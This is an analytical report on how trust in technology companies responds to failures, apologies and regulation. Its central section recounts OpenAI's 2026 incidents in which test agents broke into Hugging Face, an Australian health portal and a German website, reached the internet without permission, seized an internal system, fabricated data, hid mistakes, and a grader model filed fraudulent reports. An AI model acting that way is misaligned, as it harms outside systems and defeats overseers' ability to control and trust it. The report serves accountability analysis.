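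Data centres are another cause of hostility. The Annenberg researchers found that opposition to new data centres in respondents' own areas rose from 49 to 61 per cent in about four months. Over the same period, the share who expected AI to harm the country did not change significantly. Answers to a question about "AI companies" could reflect anger about electricity bills and land as well as about a rogue agent.

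Party politics can change trust in an institution even when its conduct is not the main issue. AP-NORC found that as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between 2024 and 2026, the share of Republicans with at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies rose from 26 to 49 per cent, while the share of Democrats fell from 72 to 41 per cent. Something similar may be happening to AI developers. Axios (2026) reports that the gap between Republicans' and Democrats' ratings of OpenAI's reputation has widened from 1 point to 12 since 2024.

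Among people who know the brands, AI is the tenth most distrusted of the 198 brand categories that Morning Consult tracks. Amodei has called the industry's problem "fundamentally a crisis of trust", rooted in decades of scepticism towards big institutions. That explanation is incomplete, because general scepticism can't explain why AI does worse than most other categories. It also suits the head of an AI company, because it attributes less of the distrust to what AI companies have done.

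These influences also make recoveries hard to interpret. If OpenAI had apologised in late September 2026, it could have cited Navigator's 10-point rise as proof that the apology worked.

### A study that could separate the causes

Researchers would do better to interview the same people before and after a failure, and to ask them about another company that had no such failure. Since nobody knows when the next failure will come, they would have to hold the interviews regularly.

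The Annenberg survey shows that interviewing the same people again is feasible. In total, 1,241 people took part in both waves, 93 per cent of the original sample. Following individuals also gave a more precise estimate of change. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in opposition to data centres ran from 9.0 to 16.1 points, compared with 6.9 to 16.6 when the researchers treated the waves as separate samples.

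The second company shows what would have happened without the failure, provided that other news affects both companies equally. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI's net trust falls from 9 to 2 after a failure while Google's falls from 23 to 20. The estimated effect of the failure is:

(2 − 9) − (20 − 23) = −4 points

Distrust may spread between AI companies, as the experiments on spillover suggest. If OpenAI's failure caused one of Google's three lost points, the real effect on OpenAI was a drop of five points, which is larger than the comparison shows. Adding a company outside AI, such as a phone maker, would help reveal this spillover, although trust in that company would not reflect news that affected only AI firms.

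To test the apology, researchers could show a random half of the panel the developer's statement and give the rest only a neutral account of the failure. Both halves would see the same news about jobs and elections. Researchers could interview them after a week, a month and six months to find out how long any difference lasted. Some people in the second half would see the apology elsewhere, so the study would probably underestimate its effect.

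The researchers could also ask participants for permission to see their subscription and usage records. They would need to separately analyse people whose employers chose the product.

### How the laboratory effects compare

In laboratory experiments, a single failure can lower trust in a company by more than two points on a seven-point scale. National polls show no drop that large. The laboratory results may still be accurate, because every participant in an experiment learns of the failure, while most of the public may not.

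Suppose a failure makes 30 per cent of the people who hear about it switch from trusting a developer to distrusting it. Net trust among them falls by 60 points. If only 5 per cent of adults hear about it, net trust among all adults falls by 3 points, which even a poll with 5,000 interviews in each wave could barely detect.

xAI may be a real example. Four in five Americans have no opinion of the company. If the whole fall of 5.5 points came from the fifth who do, it would amount to about 27 points among them. That is only a rough guide, because some people will have formed or lost an opinion during the year, but it is compatible with a strong reaction among the few who were paying attention.

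The polls are weaker evidence of how long the damage lasts. Gemini had the highest net trust of the brands in the table two years after Google had to pause Gemini's generation of images of people. Google's repairs or later versions of the product may have won people back. But many people who trust Gemini now may never have heard of the pause, in which case Google's response would not explain their trust.

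## The OpenAI agent incidents of 2026, disclosure by disclosure

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where software developers share AI models. More cases came to light over the next three months, including one in which an agent got into an Australian government website. Polls can't isolate how these incidents affected trust in OpenAI, but victims, ministers, journalists and former employees reacted publicly to the company's statements, often within days.

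### The warnings and the breach

Most of what outsiders know about the weeks before the breach comes from OpenAI's 26 August technical report. The table combines dates from that report with later news.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff on call traced it to agents in a hacking test and advised that the test need not stop |
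| 5 July | After another alert, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal system, and shut it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the breach |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI linked its agents to the breach, told Hugging Face and then told the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI published its technical report |
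| 4 September | Outside researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German website in the spring |
| 10 September | OpenAI told the Australian government about its agent's intrusion |
| 16 September | OpenAI published six more cases and a plan for disclosing others |
| 29 September | OpenAI apologised to Australians |
| 9 October | OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers |
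| By 16 October | OpenAI had published 19 cases in total |

The staff on call on 27 June knew about the message board because they had traced the alert to it, but OpenAI wrote that the leaders who handled the 5 July alert did not. If so, the company had the information it needed and failed to pass it on, which most people would call incompetence. Resuming the tests on 7 July is harder to excuse. Those leaders had fixed the weaknesses they knew about, but by then they also knew that agents had taken over an internal system.

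Nguyen and colleagues count 64 days between the first sighting in May and 29 July, when OpenAI shut down the last running version of the models involved. OpenAI could also accurately cite a much shorter delay, since it told Hugging Face about its part in the breach on the day it made the connection and told the public a day later. The company was slow to act on signs of trouble, but it disclosed its role promptly once it knew whom its agents had harmed.

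### OpenAI's explanations in July and August

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) explained that its models had broken into Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a test. It promised to investigate and to strengthen its protections. It did not apologise or mention the warnings of May and June. The headline described OpenAI and Hugging Face as partners addressing a security incident, rather than as the intruder and the victim.

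Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, was generous at first. *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that he saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, and OpenAI's statement quoted him thanking the company for its collaboration. But on 25 July he called for "radical transparency". ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that he had asked OpenAI's executives to release the details of the hack and provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence. He could still believe that OpenAI had meant no harm while wanting evidence that it had understood its mistake.

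OpenAI was slow to provide that evidence. On 23 July, its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the breach, saying the company was still investigating (Fortune, 2026).

By 29 July, Hugging Face had published a 23-page report with contributions from OpenAI. OpenAI had also added seven bullet points to its own statement, according to Fortune (2026).

Developers have good reasons to wait for an investigation before explaining a failure. On 28 July, OpenAI said it had deactivated the unreleased model behind most of the activity. It later disclosed in its technical report that it had shut down another version from the same family on 29 July. The earlier statement may still have been literally true, but readers would probably have thought the shutdown was complete.

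The August report was far more candid. In it, OpenAI disclosed the May sighting, the 27 June decision and the resumption of the tests. OpenAI also admitted in an accompanying post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that training had sometimes reinforced the kind of cheating that drove the breach. A company concerned only with its image would probably have left these facts out, which makes the rest of the account easier to believe.

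OpenAI accepted more responsibility in the post than in the technical report. In the report, it wrote only that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the post, it wrote that they "should have", and that the incident "should never have occurred". Neither document includes an explicit apology.

OpenAI also said it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. It said this caused significant costs and delays. A costly pause is better evidence of good faith than a statement alone, but outsiders couldn't tell how much the pause cost, or how much of it OpenAI would have needed anyway to secure its own systems.

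One of its promises directly addressed the decision of 27 June. For the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Pausing would become the default, and staff would need a reason to let a suspicious test continue.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, thought the timeline was the interesting part of the report because it showed how early OpenAI had known about the problem. Washenko (2026), in *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*, welcomed the transparency but would have preferred to be able to really trust the company's people.

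OpenAI had also let two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its models' behaviour and publish their own report, which gave readers some evidence that did not depend on OpenAI's word. But Nguyen and colleagues point out that METR acknowledged leaving out several subjects, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the breach extended and whether the planned remedies would work. These are among the things people would most want to know before trusting the company again.

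### The German website

On 4 September, Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) described new research showing that OpenAI agents had turned a German website into a bulletin board for other agents. The episode began in May, and The Jerusalem Post's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked German website, company reveals* notes that OpenAI did not initially report it.

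OpenAI replied that it had considered the incident similar to other misbehaviour it had already disclosed. The company also said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting such cases, and that it was working on one, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

This is a reasonable explanation for not treating every odd act by an agent as a public emergency. But it also confirms that OpenAI knew about the episode and chose not to disclose it separately. Discovering it late would have suggested poor monitoring, but choosing not to publish it raises the question, for people deciding whether to trust the company, of what else it has decided to leave out.

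Twelve days later, OpenAI published six more cases, all from training or testing, in which models had, for example, fabricated data or tried to conceal mistakes. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes them as the first reports under a new disclosure framework. OpenAI also introduced an internal process for reporting safety problems, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). That process at least addressed the problem of early July, when leaders reportedly did not know what their staff had seen.

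OpenAI also warned, alongside the promise, that it doubted the industry had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. This may well be true, but it also shifts attention from OpenAI's decisions to a problem its competitors share.

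### The Australian Medicare breach

In June, an OpenAI agent got into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) and Kanchwala's *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'* (2026) give that month, but ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) gives 18 July.

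OpenAI told the government on 10 September by emailing a department's generic address. Officials were not confident they understood what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September. The next day Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, who was in New York for the United Nations General Assembly, complained to Sam Altman by phone and then made the breach public.

The files contained aggregate statistics rather than patients' records, and Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the agent's impact "relatively minor". But he called the delay in reporting the incident "utterly unacceptable". Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" and also objected to how it had notified the government.

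On 29 September, OpenAI apologised for both the breach and its response to it. "We are sorry and working to do better in the future," it said, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). OpenAI said the breach occurred while it was training an internal model without all the safeguards of its public products. This might reassure ChatGPT users, but it is less comforting for a government whose website the model had entered, because it means OpenAI let a less protected model reach the outside world.

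Albanese replied that OpenAI had been "very constructive and open" since the breach became public. This was much warmer than his comments five days earlier, but he was praising the company's recent cooperation and did not excuse the earlier delay. A government taskforce would still examine whether OpenAI had broken the law, and local media reported that the company's chief strategy officer would appear before a parliamentary inquiry in October. Albanese also spoke of AI's potential for economic growth and science, so he had reasons besides the apology to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

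### The dismissed researchers

OpenAI's candour in August depended partly on the outsiders it had given access, and in October it was accused of punishing employees who worked with them. On 9 October, it confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information.

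The researchers disputed this in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said that the company had told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and the letter said that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports both sides' accounts.

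OpenAI denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out, but gave few details. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company answered the letter with both an internal memo and a public statement. Nguyen and colleagues side with the researchers, who they say raised alarms about OpenAI's internal processes, and they consider the dismissals telling.

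Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a confidentiality rule because they thought safety required it, and OpenAI may have enforced the rule more strictly than it would have against someone who shared harmless information. To settle this, an outsider would need to see what the researchers sent to METR and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by other employees.

The dispute matters for trust even while unresolved. The researchers feared that how OpenAI had communicated about their dismissals would discourage others from disagreeing openly about safety. If they were right, the next team to see an agent behave strangely might hesitate to report it or to tell an outside evaluator. Even people who accept OpenAI's technical explanation of the July breach could wonder whether its explanation of the next one would be as complete. The researchers also urged OpenAI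 to keep its promise to allow independent safety monitors inside the company.

### Does OpenAI disclose more than its rivals?

In an interview reported on 6 October, Altman argued that OpenAI was unusually open about its failures. He thought many of its peers would keep quiet if a model logged in with a password it had found online, or used a well-known security hole that most websites had closed. He expected to disclose more cases, but knew of none as serious as those already public. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*, adds that OpenAI gives affected organisations time to fix security flaws and often lets them decide whether to go public.

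By 16 October, the total had reached 19. The cases dated from January to 6 October, but most were from May or June. OpenAI rated two of the four most recently disclosed as critical. In one, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, points out that all four happened in June, and that OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September.

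Altman's argument is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can count the incidents that other companies haven't disclosed. Suppose one developer has 20 incidents and publishes 19, while another has 40 and publishes two. The first would look much worse in the news, despite having fewer incidents and disclosing more of them. Treating the number of published incidents as a measure of danger therefore gives companies a reason to publish fewer.

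Even granting all of this, critics could still object that OpenAI disclosed things late or left them out. Allowing time for repairs doesn't explain the Australian case, where the government complained that it had not heard about the breach for months. It also doesn't explain the case of the German website, which OpenAI had decided did not need a separate disclosure. Nguyen and colleagues think the public record is still incomplete.

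In the case of 6 October, an AI model that OpenAI used to grade other models had tried to upload fraudulent reports about its findings. OpenAI published the case within ten days, whereas it had taken months to publish most of the earlier ones. The quick disclosure is some evidence that the company's new process is working, but not much, because it is only one case.

The same case also gave people a reason to doubt one of OpenAI's promises from August. The company had said it was expanding its use of graders that check how a model completes a task, as well as whether it does. A grader that files false reports can't be relied on to catch misbehaviour, and Forlini takes the case as an example of why having AI models grade one another can be a problem.

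Anthropic disclosed an incident of its own the same summer. SC Media UK's *OpenAI-Hugging Face* grouped it with OpenAI's when discussing lessons for security chiefs at British companies. If two leading developers had incidents within months of each other, OpenAI's breach is weaker evidence that it was unusually careless, because careful companies may have such failures too. Anthropic's incident doesn't excuse how OpenAI handled its warnings. To judge which company behaved better, an outsider would have to compare when each first noticed a problem, how soon it told those affected, and whether it made the incident public itself.

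### Who accepted which response

OpenAI used nearly every kind of response to a failure at some point, and people reacted to the same response in different ways.

| OpenAI's response | Type | Who accepted it, at least partly | Who did not, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of 21 July and its updates | Explanation, withdrawal of the model, promise | Delangue, who saw no malicious intent | Delangue and other executives, who wanted more details |
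| Report of 26 August | Explanation, pause in training, promise | Washenko, who welcomed the transparency | Nguyen and colleagues, because OpenAI had continued after warnings |
| Reply about the German website | Explanation, promise | | Nguyen and colleagues, who thought the record incomplete |
| Apology of 29 September | Apology, explanation, promise | Albanese, who praised OpenAI's cooperation | The taskforce's work continued, and Albanese did not excuse the delay |
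| Statement of 9 October | Denial | | The dismissed researchers, who blamed OpenAI's commercial interests |

None of these responses prevented official scrutiny. Nguyen and colleagues list inquiries by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and a group of state attorneys general. Alabama, California, Florida and Montana have also opened separate inquiries, as has Australia's taskforce. There is also a lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach. Altman said, when asked about it, that he did not know enough about the law to say whether OpenAI could be liable. Constantin suggests that Europe's rules on reporting serious incidents may not cover the internal model that did most of the damage.

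### How well the experiments fit

The Australian case fits the research on faults and cover-ups fairly well, since the government treated the intrusion as minor and the delay as unacceptable. OpenAI may not have been hiding anything, since it discovered several other cases from June only in August or September. But a government that had heard nothing for months would have had difficulty telling whether the company was unaware of the intrusion or had withheld it.

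Albanese's warmer tone after 29 September also fits Kim and colleagues' finding that an apology helps when people blame a failure on incompetence. But by then OpenAI had also briefed his officials, shared the flaw the agent had found and explained the cause, and any of these could have mattered more than the apology.

The August report supports the worry that candid companies give their critics more material. Nguyen and colleagues built their timeline of failures from OpenAI's own disclosures, and the decision of 27 June is some of their best evidence. Critics would have had a weaker case if OpenAI had published only the July statement.

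The experiments on broken promises are less directly applicable here, because most of the 19 incidents happened before OpenAI made its promises in August. The earlier incidents are evidence about how the company used to monitor its agents, though someone who reads about all 19 might think it has repeatedly broken its word. The grader's false reports in October are a fairer test of the promises, but they are too little evidence to show whether OpenAI has improved.

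One case can't confirm any of these predictions, because nobody can observe how Australia would have reacted without an apology, or how Delangue would have reacted to a full account in July. The theory could also explain the opposite result. If Albanese had stayed angry, one could say he saw the delay as a breach of integrity, for which apologies do little good.

The people whose reactions are on record are also far from a random sample of the public. Albanese had to answer to voters for a breach that his security agencies had missed. The researchers had just lost their jobs, and Delangue was asking OpenAI for $100 million in computing power.

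## How regulators respond to admissions and promises

A ChatGPT user who doubts OpenAI's account of a failure can do little except stop using the product. A regulator can often demand the company's records, fine it or suspend its permit, and can return to the case if the company breaks a promise. Even with these powers, a regulator has to trust the company to some extent, because officials can only ask for records they have some reason to think exist, and they often first hear about a failure from the company responsible.

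Above all, a regulator needs accurate information from a company, and one false report casts doubt on all the others. Suppose a regulator has time to check 20 incident reports a year, and one company has sent it 50. The regulator checks five and finds that one is false. It can no longer rely on the other 45, but checking them would take more than two years. An honest report, even of a serious accident, would not have caused this problem.

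Researchers rarely measure regulators' trust directly, so outsiders mostly infer it from enforcement. That is risky because fewer inspections may reflect greater trust or simply a loss of staff, and a settlement may reflect belief in the company's promises or fear of losing in court. The inference is safer when an agency treats similar companies differently after one of them confesses, or when it publishes reasons it might have to defend before a judge.

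### Persuasion first, punishment later

Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, proposed that regulators should match their response to how a company behaves. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* describes their model as arguably the most influential of its kind in recent years. They drew it as a pyramid, with the mildest responses at the wide base because most cases should end there. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation in practice* (2020) gives a typical sequence, which runs roughly as follows:

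1. The regulator explains the purpose of the rule and tries to persuade the company to comply.
2. If persuasion fails, it sends a warning letter.
3. If the company ignores the warning, it imposes a civil penalty.
4. If the company still resists, it seeks criminal penalties or revokes the company's licence.

The regulator should also return to milder measures once the company cooperates. Valerie Braithwaite (2007), in *Responsive Regulation and Taxation*, adds that officials should explain their disapproval fully, listen to objections and increase the penalty when they see no genuine effort to comply.

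Persuasion and the threat of severe penalties depend on each other. John Braithwaite argues that companies cooperate at the base of the pyramid because they know the regulator can escalate to harsher penalties. Suppose that complying with a rule costs a company $3 million and that the fine for ignoring it is $20 million. A company that cares only about money will comply if it thinks the chance of a fine is above 15 per cent, while one that wants to obey the law will comply anyway. The regulator usually can't tell which kind it is dealing with, but it can use few resources to find out by trying persuasion.

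In October 2026, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), announced that ten AI developers had changed how they handled data (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). This looks like regulation by persuasion, the base of the pyramid. However, the ICO can impose large fines, and the result doesn't show how many of the ten would have changed without that threat.

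Critics worry that friendly regulators become captured, meaning they start to serve the companies they oversee. An official who spends years negotiating with the same executives may come to share their view of what is reasonable, or may hope for a job with them. Ayres and Braithwaite accepted that the repeated contact that makes cooperation possible also makes capture easier. To counter this, they proposed giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator and a place in the negotiations. That would be difficult with AI developers, whose test results can contain trade secrets or instructions for causing harm. Companies could also capture the groups.

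Escalation can also be too slow. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission announced preliminary findings that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements. The Commission had opened the proceedings 31 months earlier, in April 2024, and Meta can still respond before any final decision (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). A company that earned $2 million a month by breaking a rule would make $62 million in that time, and a $50 million fine would still leave it ahead. An AI developer could release and retire several generations of models in the same period.

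Starting gently makes even less sense when the first failure could do irreversible harm. Braithwaite treats starting gently as a presumption rather than a fixed rule, so a regulator can skip the gentler steps. But the regulator has to recognise the danger early enough to do so, and the company may be the only one that knows about it.

The same dependence applies when a regulator eases enforcement in response to better conduct. The regulator has to know whether conduct has improved, and a company that falsifies its reports can earn lenient treatment without changing its conduct.

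### Companies that report their own violations

Under the 1995 Audit Policy of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), a company can avoid the punitive part of a fine if it finds a violation through its own checks, reports it promptly, corrects it and takes steps to prevent a repeat. The EPA can still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the law.

When regulators reduce fines for companies that report their own violations, a company that confesses isn't necessarily acting out of conscience. If reporting a violation cuts the fine from $100,000 to $10,000, even an entirely selfish company should report it when it thinks inspectors have more than a 10 per cent chance of finding it.

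Confessions may still help regulators identify companies that police themselves. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) found that regulators treated self-reports as a sign of good self-policing and moved enforcement resources away from companies that submitted them. Companies that reported violations and committed to policing themselves then improved their compliance and environmental performance, so the regulators' leniency seems to have been justified on average.

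In a 2008 version of the research, Toffel and Short found that, on average, accidents and other abnormal events that released toxic pollution became less common at facilities that had committed to self-policing, and regulators reduced their scrutiny of those facilities. The evidence for both effects was strong among facilities with clean records, but there was no evidence for either among facilities with more troubled records. Self-reporting was therefore least informative about the facilities with troubled records, which regulators had more reason to worry about.

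Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when companies kept their promises to police themselves, using data on industrial facilities covered by the US Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and if they had committed without being explicitly threatened with punishment. Those with poor records were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace traditional deterrence.

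A company that makes a promise to end a prosecution gets what it wants as soon as the regulator accepts, while one that expects regular inspections has a continuing reason to keep its word. This may explain why surveillance helped and threats did not. AI developers often make promises in the middle of an outcry, which is closer to the situation of a company facing prosecution. If the environmental results carry over to AI, such a promise would be more reliable if the regulator planned to keep inspecting after the outcry had passed.

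This research also has a selection problem. Companies chose whether to confess, and those that did may already have been planning to improve, perhaps because they had hired better managers. In that case, the regulators could still use a confession to predict better conduct, but the confession would not have caused it.

The amount of forgiveness a government offers also matters. Guerrero and Innes studied US states that had passed laws protecting companies that audited themselves, using data on industries in each state from 1989 to 2003. Laws with limited immunity tended to reduce both toxic pollution and government enforcement. Laws with sweeping immunity increased pollution and inspections, because companies that expected forgiveness had less reason to prevent pollution. Sweeping immunity should also make confessions less informative, since careless companies can confess with as little penalty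 as careful ones.

Companies seem to know that regulators can be more lenient with those that cooperate. Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, studied the 33/50 program, in which companies volunteered to cut their releases of certain toxic chemicals. Their evidence supports the theory that regulators rewarded volunteers with less scrutiny and that companies volunteered expecting this. If a regulator eases scrutiny whenever a company volunteers, some companies will therefore volunteer mainly to avoid scrutiny.

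### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi. The robotaxi belonged to Cruise, the self-driving unit of General Motors (GM). It hit her and stopped. Then, without detecting that she was underneath, it pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise staff met officials the next day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging, but Cruise said it had shown the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise concluded in January 2024 that staff had intended to play the full video but had internet problems. Staff had also decided to rely on the video instead of describing the dragging aloud. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators rather than a plan to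 deceive them. Its report also revealed that the Justice Department was investigating (Liedtke, 2024).

Cruise also had to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, and left the dragging out of its report. Prosecutors quoted by Courthouse News said that Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day, but did not correct the report, and left the dragging out of another report ten days later.

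NHTSA therefore had a video that showed what happened and a report that was misleading. Cruise could say that it had handed over the evidence, but an official who trusted the report might have seen no reason to study the video. Regulators can't treat access to records as a substitute for candour, because they still have to know what to look for.

| Date | What happened | What it responded to |
|---|---|---|
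| 24 October 2023 | The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars | The danger to the public and the misrepresentation of safety information |
| November 2023 | Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their software | The crash |
| June 2024 | California's Public Utilities Commission approved a $112,500 penalty | The withheld information |
| September 2024 | NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty | The incomplete reports |
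| November 2024 | Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine | The false report |

Authorities imposed these penalties, about $2.1 million in total, over what Cruise had told officials, not for hitting or dragging the pedestrian. Martha Boersch, a federal prosecutor, said self-driving car companies "must be fully truthful" with their regulators (Claims Journal, 2024). A Department of Transportation investigator similarly blamed Cruise's "lack of candor", according to NBC Bay Area's *Cruise admits to filing false report*.

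The suspension probably hurt Cruise far more than the fines did. Within days, Cruise stopped running driverless cars anywhere in the United States. Its chief executive resigned in November 2023, and GM stopped funding the robotaxi business about a year later. But it's unclear how much of the suspension was punishment for withholding information, because the DMV also cited safety.

The timing doesn't show why the DMV suspended Cruise's permits either. The DMV left the permits in place after the meeting on 3 October, received the full video on 13 October and suspended the permits 11 days later. Officials may have acted because they felt misled. But the missing footage also showed a more serious fault than the collision itself, since the car had driven off with a person underneath it. If Cruise had described everything on 3 October, the DMV might have suspended the permits sooner, on safety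 grounds alone.

The criminal case ended in a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors hold back a charge as long as the company meets certain conditions. The charge was providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation, according to the Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. RetailWire's *GM’s Self-Driving Car Company Cruise Admits To Submitting False Report* (2024) explains that Cruise had to cooperate with government inquiries, submit annual reports and set up a safety compliance programme for three years or risk prosecution. Prosecutors still accepted a promise, but they could check it every year and punish Cruise for breaking it.

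Regulators don't always punish a failure of disclosure more than the underlying failure. In September 2026, Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for not answering a legally binding request for information (Ofcom, 2026). The provider had introduced age checks by then but still had to pay for the period without them. Unlike Cruise, which gave NHTSA a false account, the provider gave no answer, so Ofcom at least knew that information was missing.

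### Facebook's promise to the Federal Trade Commission

In November 2011, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Facebook of deceiving its users about privacy, for example by making public some information that they had chosen to keep private. In a settlement that the FTC made final in August 2012, Facebook promised not to misrepresent its privacy practices and to get users' express consent before sharing their information more widely than their settings allowed. It also agreed to outside assessments of its privacy programme every two years for 20 years.

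A company can publicly admit mistakes without conceding anything that a court could use against it. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, publicly admitted that the company had made "a bunch of mistakes", but Facebook expressly denied the FTC's allegations in the settlement. One commissioner, Thomas Rosch, voted against the settlement partly because of this denial. The majority may have cared less about an admission because the order would bind Facebook either way.

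Facebook paid no fine in 2012 because the FTC generally can't impose one for a first deception of this kind. But under the settlement, any breach of the order could bring a civil penalty, so Facebook's promise was no longer what the trust experiments call cheap talk.

In July 2019, the FTC alleged that Facebook had broken the 2012 order by, among other things, misleading users about how far they could stop apps from collecting their data through friends. Facebook had announced in 2014 that it would end this kind of collection, but it let some app developers continue for years. It agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9 per cent of its 2018 revenue, and to create an independent privacy committee on its board. Zuckerberg would have to certify personally that the company was complying.

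The FTC responded to one set of privacy failures at Facebook with an order and no fine, and to a later set with a record $5 billion penalty and much closer supervision. This is roughly what Ayres and Braithwaite recommend. But the size of the penalty doesn't show how much trust the FTC had lost in Facebook. By 2019, Facebook had far more users, and the revelation that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of them had caused an international scandal. Facebook's violation of the order gave the FTC the legal power to impose the penalty, but the scandal may explain much of its size.

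The seven years in between also show that a promise is not reliable just because it is legally binding. The accounting firm PwC assessed Facebook's privacy programme under the order and told the FTC that the programme's controls were working effectively between February 2015 and February 2017. During that period, Facebook learned that Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data. The FTC opened its investigation only after journalists exposed the story in March 2018.

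Two of the FTC's five commissioners, Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Slaughter, voted against the 2019 settlement because they thought it was too weak. It did not hold Zuckerberg personally responsible, and it released the company from other possible claims. Investors seemed unworried, as Facebook's shares rose the day newspapers first reported the size of the fine. In 2023, the FTC accused the company, by then called Meta, of breaking the new order too. Meta disputed the accusation.

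### X's restrictions on Grok's image tools

After Grok began editing photographs to undress real people, X restricted its image tools quickly, but only after a public outcry. The restrictions did not stop every sexualised image, and regulators had to decide how to judge them.

Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes* reports that three days later Ofcom welcomed X's restrictions but said it would continue investigating. Ofcom wanted to know whether X had properly assessed the risk and protected people beforehand, which a later restriction couldn't show. The speed of the fix also makes it harder to see why X had not made it before.

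On 17 February, Ofcom announced that its researchers would test X and Grok over the next few weeks using accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline (2026). It also demanded information from X, which had to reply accurately, completely and on time or face fines. Officials could compare the test results with X's answers.

Ofcom responded differently to X's corrections in two parts of the same investigation. It had found that, under certain conditions, accounts without a verified age could still see pornography on X. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that X changed this immediately when officials raised it. On 14 October, Ofcom paused that part of the case without deciding whether X had broken the law. It continued to investigate X's duties on illegal content, which include preventing the spread of child sexual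 abuse material and intimate images shared without consent.

Ofcom's decision to narrow the case doesn't show how much it trusted X. Ofcom gave X's changes as one reason, but it also wanted to make progress efficiently, and it kept the right to return to the parts it had set aside. The decision could still reflect more trust in X's repair of the age checks than in its repair of Grok. The flaw in the age checks was narrow, and Ofcom had discovered it from the evidence it was gathering, so it was probably well placed to judge whether X had fixed it. The reports about Grok involved much more serious and widespread harm.

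X's separate promises about terrorist and hateful posts show more clearly how Ofcom handles commitments. Ofcom accepted several of these promises in May 2026, and X agreed to send it performance data every quarter for 12 months. After the first report, Ofcom said that X was reviewing users' complaints faster but that it still had concerns about how effectively X removed illegal posts, according to Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation*. Ofcom had accepted the promises without assuming that X would keep them, and it could use the data to see where X was falling short.

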